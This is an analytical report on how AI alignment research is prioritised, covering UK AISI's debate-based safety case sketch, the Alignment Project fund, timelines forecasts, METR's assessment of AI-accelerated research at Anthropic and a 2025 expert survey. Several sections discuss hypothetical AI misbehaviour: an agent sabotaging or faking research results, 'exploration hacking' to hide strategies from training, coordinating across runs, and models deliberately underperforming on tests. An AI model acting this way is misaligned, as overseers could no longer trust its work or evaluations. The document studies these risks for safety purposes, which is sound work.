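Some of the risk research gives officials a number they can use directly. In 2026, UK AISI found that the cyber skills of leading open models matched those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other tests are more closely related to alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to check whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. Such a test might catch a model that already misbehaves, but it can't show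 how to train a stronger model that won't. The institute also wants to learn how to do that, because it expects oversight and control to become unreliable for very capable systems.

### Working backwards from a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in other dangerous industries write them about real equipment. The institute's alignment team writes rough ones, which it calls sketches, about AI systems that don't exist yet. It uses them to find research problems:

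1. Choose a promising alignment method and list what would have to be true for a system trained this way to be safe.
2. Break each claim into smaller ones, until a proof or an experiment could support each of them.
3. Mark the claims that nobody can support yet.
4. Restate each gap as a question in an existing field, find people with the right expertise and pay them to work on it.

UK AISI gave its reasons in a post about the research agenda. The value of one piece of alignment research often depends on what other people are doing, and researchers find these connections hard to see. They therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much. A sketch shows how the pieces depend on each other and lets a mathematician or an economist contribute without first learning the whole field.

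The team started with honesty because many routes to disaster involve an AI system deceiving people, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. The team wanted to support its claims with "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will meet a specification if its training has enough of everything it needs, such as time, good data and network capacity. The team thought that experiments on current models might be too weak to establish safety, and that a complete formal proof about a real system was probably unachievable. An asymptotic guarantee lies between the two, but someone still has to show that real training comes close enough to the conditions the proof assumes.

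### The sketch based on debate

When developers train two AI systems through debate, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a capable opponent will expose a false answer, so both systems learn to be honest even about questions the judge couldn't answer alone. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a point small enough for a person to judge. The sketch compares this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of who is better, even though it follows only one of the possible sequences of moves.

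Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI agent slightly better than people at AI research. A company runs it in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on work that would take people one or two weeks. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To argue that it won't, the company would have to defend four claims:

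| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement | The agent may be avoiding some winning strategies |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers, with few errors | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every possible argument | Human judges have biases, and small changes might alter the answer |
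| The agent makes no more errors in use than the company allowed for | Training continues while the company uses it | This works only if a few errors can't do great harm |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent may be able to coordinate across several runs |

The last claim depends partly on arithmetic. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and makes errors in 0.5 percent of them, or about 5. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, one run is very unlikely to be enough. But ten runs would produce about 50 errors, so the company has to stop the agent from carrying a plan from one run to the next. Resetting the datacentre is supposed to do this.

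#### From a gap to a research question

The first claim is an example of how the team turns a gap into a question. An agent's score can stop improving because the agent has found the best way to play, or because it has never tried some strategy that would have done better. In both cases the company sees only that the score has levelled off. A capable agent might also avoid a strategy on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might know a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to hear. If it never uses the argument, training can't reward it for doing so, and the agent goes on hiding it.

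Buhl and colleagues guessed that exploration hacking was the main way for training to settle on the wrong behaviour. They called this "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank. They also didn't know how to rule exploration hacking out, so they asked how a developer could show that a model isn't passing up large rewards it could have earned. They preferred this question to asking whether a model is "scheming" because a missed reward is easier to define.

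Several kinds of researcher could work on this question. Someone who runs experiments could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back. Others could train models to hold back and then test ways of preventing it. Interpretability researchers could look for "bad contexts", situations in which a model would answer differently. They could do this without reverse-engineering the whole network, which the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had found hard. People working on the rules of debate could assume that someone else would solve this part.

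A gap under the second claim needs a different specialist, a complexity theorist. A dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side could find in a practical amount of time. The team hoped to prevent this with new rules called prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks an answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The rules work only if slightly different estimates would lead to the same final answer, a property called stability. The sketch contains no evidence that real questions have this property. When a question lacks it, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful. Theorists have proved that unstable computations can be made stable in other settings, so the team asked whether anyone could prove something similar about arguments in ordinary language. A complexity theorist could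 attempt this without knowing much about AI safety.

### The Alignment Project

The institute could not answer all these questions itself, so in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million for outside researchers. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others joined in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. This brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate reported at the launch. That is slightly less than Open Philanthropy planned to spend through its 2025 call for technical proposals.

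More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Its staff helped them improve their theories of change, plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals. While looking for more donors, Irving wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The new partners added £12 million, and 60 projects received grants.

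Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers researchers computing power, possible investment from venture capitalists and an alignment researcher at the institute to discuss ideas with.

The fund invited proposals from fields such as information theory, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute explained that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The projects it funded include:

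- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.
- At the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, five researchers have two years of full-time funding to study how models recognise tests, the problem that undermined Anthropic's first alignment results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
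- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* listed Bengio as a member of the fund's advisory board. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but a public fund should explain how it handles it. The companies' donations raise a similar concern, because the institute tests models from companies that support the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The conflict is less serious because the money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's own budget, but the institute would still find it awkward to lose such a donor.

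By August 2026 the fund's homepage listed no research findings. The institute had announced the grants only six months earlier, so the lack of findings is weak evidence about the quality of the projects.

### Can researchers solve the parts separately?

UK AISI wrote that most of its open problems did not depend on one another, and that the problems already known were enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

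The debate sketch gives some reason for doubt. Proof that an agent has tried every promising strategy is much more useful if the debate game rewards correct answers. If the game rewards persuasive mistakes, a more thorough search might only find more persuasive ones. Researchers can study the two questions separately, but neither answer would be much use to a developer without the other. The safety case also needs all four of its claims to be true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 percent. The team's answer is to combine debate with other evidence, such as tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internals, so that safety doesn't depend on one chain of claims.

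Some problems may also be hard to narrow. One commenter on the research agenda gave the example of systematic human error, meaning mistakes that judges make predictably. The commenter wrote that almost any error looks systematic given a detailed enough model of people, and the problem grows until it is as large as alignment itself. A member of the team proposed assuming instead that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. Under the debate rules, an answer would then be reported as uncertain if errors on those questions could reverse it. The team member admitted that this was still a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than before. It makes the problem manageable, but someone would still have to find out how large the share is.

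In June 2026 Irving, Jacob Pfau and others from the alignment team announced that they were starting a nonprofit, Resolution, with Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution's explanation of the decision put much more emphasis on how research areas interact. Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might supply the aim, but its designers need to know what a network is likely to learn. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to combine their results.

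This is a real change of emphasis but not a complete reversal, since Resolution will have separate research divisions, still expects one field to set problems for another, and may eventually make grants. An outsider can prove a clearly stated theorem alone, but needs much more contact with other researchers to decide which theorem matters or to notice that someone else's result has made it irrelevant. The Alignment Project offered its grantees some of that contact through the institute's own researchers, but it had to support 60 projects in eight countries.

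### Is it the right safety case?

Irving helped invent debate in 2018 and wrote the sketch with three others, so the institute began with a method its chief scientist already believed in. When UK AISI introduced the fund's research areas, it acknowledged that many of the alignment questions were about debate and similar methods because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those methods. It invited proposals on other subjects and said it wanted to describe those areas in equal detail.

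Experimental support for debate is limited. Debates have helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text the judges couldn't read. Buhl and colleagues noted that this benefit had not carried over to debates where the judges had the same or nearly the same information as the debaters. Those debates are closer to supervising a system that is simply more intelligent than its judge.

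The commenter who raised the problem of human error didn't expect debate to work, but thought many of the questions drawn from the sketch would be useful anyway. The team agreed that some of the results should be useful without debate. This is a good reason to prioritise gaps that would appear in several safety cases. Exploration hacking could undermine many methods that train a model with rewards, whereas a theorem about prover-estimator debate might be useless if developers choose another method.

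The sketch also covers only situations in which a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues accepted that the most dangerous systems probably wouldn't meet this condition. They hoped that early, carefully contained systems could do alignment research to prepare for them, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned. They also thought some of their techniques might extend to more dangerous uses. But they concluded that, even within its limits, the argument was "not strong with current techniques".

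*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term but often use safety cases to justify finished systems. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism, because the team wrote it to guide research long before anyone could build the system. But the team started with a favoured method and considered what would make it work, rather than starting with what could go wrong, as in a hazard analysis. The institute's autonomous systems team does hazard analysis, using methods from nuclear power and aviation to map how people could lose control of AI. Starting more sketches from that work might reveal gaps that a defender of debate would miss.

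Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has a more basic doubt. In a public discussion with Irving in August 2026, he suggested that current human institutions could not align superintelligence (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers could fill many of the gaps in a sketch without getting much closer to a safe system. However, a well-drawn sketch could help to show this if one of its claims stayed unsupported after good specialists had spent years on it.

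### How the institute reports its progress

The sketches could be a good way to measure progress, since anyone could check which gaps a project had filled. The institute promised to keep its list of open problems up to date, but its public accounts of the Alignment Project have covered applications, partners and money rather than progress on particular gaps. UK AISI's *Grants* describes programmes that tie payments to milestone reports. These reports help the institute supervise its grantees, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it chose the right problems. Many of the funded projects also have little to do with debate, so even a successful round of grants would only partly test the safety case method.

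The institute's plans for the fund have also changed. In February 2026 it said applications for another round would open that summer. By August it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and other senior alignment researchers had left in the meantime, but the institute has not publicly linked their departures to the change. It still has an alignment team, and in October it advertised for someone to lead its work on the risks of AI agents (*Current openings at AI Security Institute*).

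In 2025 the institute's alignment team wrote that no known technical protection was reliable for systems beyond AGI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said on 30 November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

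## Forecasting and measurement as separate organisations

Researchers need to fill the gaps in a safety case before companies build the systems it describes. Most of the people estimating how much time this leaves are now at organisations that do little alignment research.

### Why forecasters and evaluators work separately

MIRI housed the forecasting group AI Impacts while MIRI's own researchers worked on theory. Open Philanthropy first supported AI Impacts in December 2016. It later renewed the grant with $100,000 over two years, paid through MIRI, for work on strategic questions about advanced AI. The renewal came to $50,000 a year, compared with $1.25 million a year for the grant Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI in October 2017.

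Open Philanthropy also needed forecasts for its own decisions. Its advisers' verdict on MIRI in 2016, and therefore the value of a grant, had depended partly on how soon transformative AI might arrive. Around the start of 2019, the funder began building a "worldview investigations" team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on AI. Carlsmith, who joined at that time, recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that an early summary of its hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

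Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation done by biological systems, and Carlsmith estimated how much computation a human brain performs. Tom Davidson wrote about how quickly AI might then improve and whether it could cause explosive economic growth. Other reports dealt with the dangers of AI. The team wanted the reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who distrusted the funder's staff could either accept it or show where it went wrong. It followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed analyses of programmes such as malaria nets. But GiveWell can draw on trials that compare people with and without nets, while the AI reports had to rely much more on analogies and long-run trends.

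The Alignment Research Center (ARC) at first did both theory and measurement. Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, founded ARC to work on alignment theory. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* describes one of its problems as finding a method that makes an AI system honestly report what it knows. A second group, ARC Evals, tested what models could do. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and about two months later it took the name METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research).

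ARC Evals described the move as the end of an incubation period, so the arrangement was apparently always temporary. PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR* quotes the start of the first announcement, which says that ARC began as a small alignment group. The two halves also needed different resources, since a few theorists can work without anyone's permission, while evaluators need engineers, computing power and agreements with the companies whose models they test.

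ARC still works on theory. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) divides the organisation's work into capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, and says all three will inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. METR's results are therefore meant more for people deciding whether a model is safe to train or release than for people choosing an alignment problem to work on. However, METR planned to start work on alignment safety cases in 2026, which would bring it closer to alignment research again.

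The AI Futures Project became independent for a different reason. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a forecast in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". OpenAI hired him a year later, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a promised sequel never appeared because he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 and set up the project to write the sequel. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent.

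### How timelines change the value of an agenda

An invented example shows why a research group might care about these forecasts. Agenda A is worth 1 unit and pays off in one year. Agenda B is worth 5 and pays off in eight. Suppose that neither is of any use once decisive AI arrives, meaning systems so powerful that later alignment research can't change the outcome. Each agenda's score is its worth multiplied by the chance that decisive AI comes after its payoff date:

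| Timelines | Chance AI comes after year 1 | Score of A | Chance AI comes after year 8 | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Longer | 95% | 0.95 | 60% | 3.0 |

A's score hardly changes, while B's is six times as high with longer timelines. Small forecasting errors can also change the ranking. In the first row, B would overtake A if the chance of decisive AI coming after year eight were 17 percent instead of 10, and no forecaster can reliably distinguish those probabilities for an event without precedent.

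A planner who thinks the two rows equally likely can average them, which gives A 0.875 and B 1.75. A has the higher expected value only if the planner is more than 87 percent sure of short timelines. In this example, uncertainty about timelines is a reason to choose B, the slower agenda, because it gains far more from long timelines than it loses from short ones.

That average assumes that a unit of progress does as much good whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighting the probability of each timeline by "leverage", the impact a strategy would have if that timeline proved correct. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that short timelines have more leverage because they are more neglected, more dangerous and easier to plan for, as less will have changed. At even odds, a unit of progress under the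 short timelines would have to do about seven times as much good for A to be the better choice. That is a large ratio, but a planner who thinks the longer timelines are fairly safe anyway might accept it.

### Could AI researchers finish the slow work?

The example also assumes that half of agenda B is worth nothing. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disagreed in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that future AIs doing research will need directions, and that people can give better ones for a subject they partly understand. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could go into a prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations, which has few short-term uses, and that it held even if long timelines were very unlikely.

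To test the argument, let q be the chance that AI researchers finish an interrupted agenda in time for people to use it. With the short timelines, the scores become:

A = 0.8 + 0.2q

B = 0.5 + 4.5q

B is ahead once q passes about 7 percent, but q could be lower than that because four things have to go right: the AI has to be good at this kind of research, somebody has to assign it the work, people have to be able to check the results, and there has to be enough time left. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, q would be about 6 percent, and A would still be slightly ahead.

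Most comments on Nesov's post were about who would assign the work. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI agents at a company would probably pursue an agenda only if the company's leaders respected it, so researchers with a slow agenda should work on their credibility and explain their theory of change. johnswentworth replied that outsiders could use whichever near-frontier model was on sale. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep more of their computing power for their own research once automation worked. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress sped up, a 90-day lag between private and public models could mean a difference in capability as large as that between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

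So far johnswentworth has been right that companies keep selling strong models, but evidence from late 2026 makes the other worry more serious. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), observed that the recent acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models. He also guessed that companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders can use.

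Checking the work may be a bigger obstacle. AI agents have done well on alignment problems with a clear score and badly on open-ended questions, so they could more easily take over an agenda of precisely stated problems, such as theorems to prove, than one still looking for the right concepts. This is a problem for Nesov's own example of agent foundations, where the hardest part has been working out which theorems matter. One commenter on the post similarly argued that the most useful preparation is a way to verify an approach before handing it over. Another objected that the AI doing the research might itself be misaligned, and sabotage would be hard to spot in a subject few people understand.

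Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines would still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Applying that reduction to the full value of B gives 0.5, the same score as if nobody ever finished the work. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument because it let them continue what they were already doing, and warned that an AI might build on a mistaken agenda. The argument is a good reason not to write off unfinished work completely, but it supports spending the remaining time writing down questions and ways to check the answers more than it supports beginning another eight-year project.

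### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, training, staffing and the use of AI. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

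Its main public evidence is a combined benchmark score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the following estimates of the recent pace relative to the earlier one:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the past |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
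| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

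Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things. METR could state its conclusions and describe in general terms what it had left out, but it accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

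Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. As a result, no one outside the company has yet confirmed its estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety. The split matters for alignment because AI that speeds up research helps most in the areas where a company chooses to use it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also recognised that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. It still criticised Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe,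 but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. The company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

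Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The essay also estimates how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation, so if only the algorithms have accelerated, they must be improving more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers' work has sped up, its speedup must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 times because easy discoveries run out first.

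Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the ninefold speed-up that Cotra calculates a threefold improvement would require. But people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work accounted for two-thirds of algorithmic progress rather than half, the required speed-up would be about fivefold.

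### The forecasts that followed

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier and called METR's work the biggest single influence on the change. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that level, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

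The group took METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is about 1.7.) It then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher would follow. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027.

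These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because much of the data comes from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration there, several of the forecasts are too early. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted any error would undermine their main conclusions.

### Whether anyone changed plans

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait could grow longer over time. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company also postponed training its next model.

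Amodei had called for slower AI development in September, before METR finished, so the assessment can explain only part of the decision. The decision concerns the pace of development and does not settle which alignment problems Anthropic will study. Anthropic's interpretability team had already mostly moved to shorter-term work, and gave other reasons for doing so. The AI Futures Project responded by recommending an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because it thinks companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher.

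It is hard to find a research group that says it replaced its technical agenda because of METR's figure. A month is little time to replace an agenda, and groups that already expected short timelines had less to change. MIRI's turn from research to policy in 2023 is a better example of timelines influencing an agenda, but MIRI relied on its own staff's estimates and had other reasons for the move.

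### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions:

| Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 | Progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% |
| Cotra, January 2026: AI agents would manage 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year | A model released in February was already at about 12 hours; in March Cotra expected more than 100 by December |
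| AI Futures Project, August 2026: even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7 times by November | Its own reading of METR's assessment was 1.7 |
| Ryan Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR's overall estimate was about 2, mostly due to AI |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first result themselves in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would begin in late 2027 at the earliest and could last until mid-2029. By November the same organisation thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings use different measures, so both could be correct, but a research group following the forecasts would have heard first that it had more time than expected and then that it had less.

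The last two rows depend on METR being right. If the total acceleration were 1.3 times, which would not have surprised METR, and AI caused 80 percent of it, AI's share would be about 1.23 times and Greenblatt's forecast would have been correct. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, and the redactions make it harder for outsiders to determine.

The measurements are also becoming less precise. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues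 (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The AI Futures Project had used time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough or whether any would be. They turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, which are easier to connect to research but often rely on programmers' own impressions.

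Forecasts this uncertain can still rule some plans out. If the chance that decisive AI is more than eight years away has fallen from 60 percent to somewhere near 10, a project that produces nothing until year eight needs an unusually large payoff. The forecasts are much less useful for choosing between a one-year project and a two-year project, because a single revision can be larger than the difference. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the replacement of programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the project had published its model. A research group can't retrain its staff that often, but it can choose long projects that produce usable results along the way, so that it has something to show if the forecasters are wrong again.

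## Expert surveys and counts of published research

Most of the organisations described so far judged their own priorities. Even if each chose sensibly, the field as a whole could still have too many people on one problem and nobody on another. Researchers have looked for such gaps by asking experts which problems deserve more effort and by counting the field's publications.

### The 2025 survey

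In May 2025 Joe O'Brien, Jeremy Dolan and colleagues published *Expert Survey*, which they described as the first attempt to rank technical research areas across all of AI reliability and security. They divided the subject into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written a key paper in one of them. Only 53, about a tenth, took part. Each respondent picked one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas inside them.

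For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on those problems.

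O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers on importance and on tractability, then multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25, which they called promise. Funders commonly use these two factors along with a third, neglectedness, which affects the score only indirectly, through the tractability question, which is about extra money.

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
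|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

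Nine of the top 15 areas involved testing, detecting or monitoring harm. Mathematical theories of why deep learning works came last.

Respondents considered some other areas very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in them. The gap was largest for access control, which averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Access control means securing the ways that people and software can reach a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so that they are harder to steal. Most of the other areas with large gaps were also in security, such as protecting the supply chain for chips and software, or stopping a model from copying itself to another computer. Two were about understanding how language models reason and getting a model to report what it knows (the problem that ARC's theorists took up). For security, O'Brien and colleagues suggested larger programmes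 lasting two to five years, which they thought governments were especially well placed to fund.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

The first-place ranking depends on three people's ratings of importance and four people's ratings of tractability. If one of the three had rated the area's importance 3 instead of 5, its average importance rating would have been 4.33 and its score 18.42, dropping it from first to sixth.

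More ratings help, but not enough to settle the order of the areas. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents and agreed more than most groups of raters did, but a rough 95 percent range for its score, treating the two averages as independent, still runs from about 17 to 22.5. The scores of all the top 15 areas fall within that range.

The ranking also compares scores from different people, because nobody rated the whole list. Biosecurity specialists scored their subject and theorists scored theirs, so a group that scores generously raises the rank of its own areas. The three lowest-ranked areas were all theories of deep learning, and each had three ratings per question, probably from the same three people. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. They hoped that asking everyone to rate familiar subjects would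 at least spread the bias evenly.

The tractability question favours research that can produce measurable results within two years, such as a new test. A theory that takes ten years to mature scores badly even if it would eventually matter more. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to advise funders who had to make decisions soon. The score also leaves out side effects. One respondent worried that better predictions of new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the area's safety benefit.

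Multiplying the averages is also a problem because they measure agreement rather than size. An expert who thinks that one area would cut the risk of severe harm by 10 percent and another by 60 percent might strongly agree that both reductions are significant and give each a 5. Unlike a score on the 80,000 Hours scale, a promise score doesn't stand for a fixed amount of good, so an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as valuable as one that scores 10.

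The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains errors. It was supposed to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of its entries averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability, and two areas that met the rule are missing.

Another 29 areas have no rank because too few people rated them, so the ranking is not a complete list of priorities. The unranked areas include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. They also include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, the subject of METR's investigation at Anthropic less than two years later.

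The general preference for testing is better supported than the order of the top five. Research on detecting hidden abilities in models, including abilities a model conceals by deliberately doing badly on a test, came sixth. Sixteen people rated it, more than rated any other area, and their ratings varied the least. At least fourteen people rated methods for designing better evaluations, and they agreed almost as closely.

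### How earlier agendas fared

Several of the research programmes described earlier correspond to areas on the survey's list:

| Area | Closest earlier case | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling models that developers don't trust | UK AISI's control research | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Debate | UK AISI's safety case sketch | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
| Getting models to report what they know | ARC's theory | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
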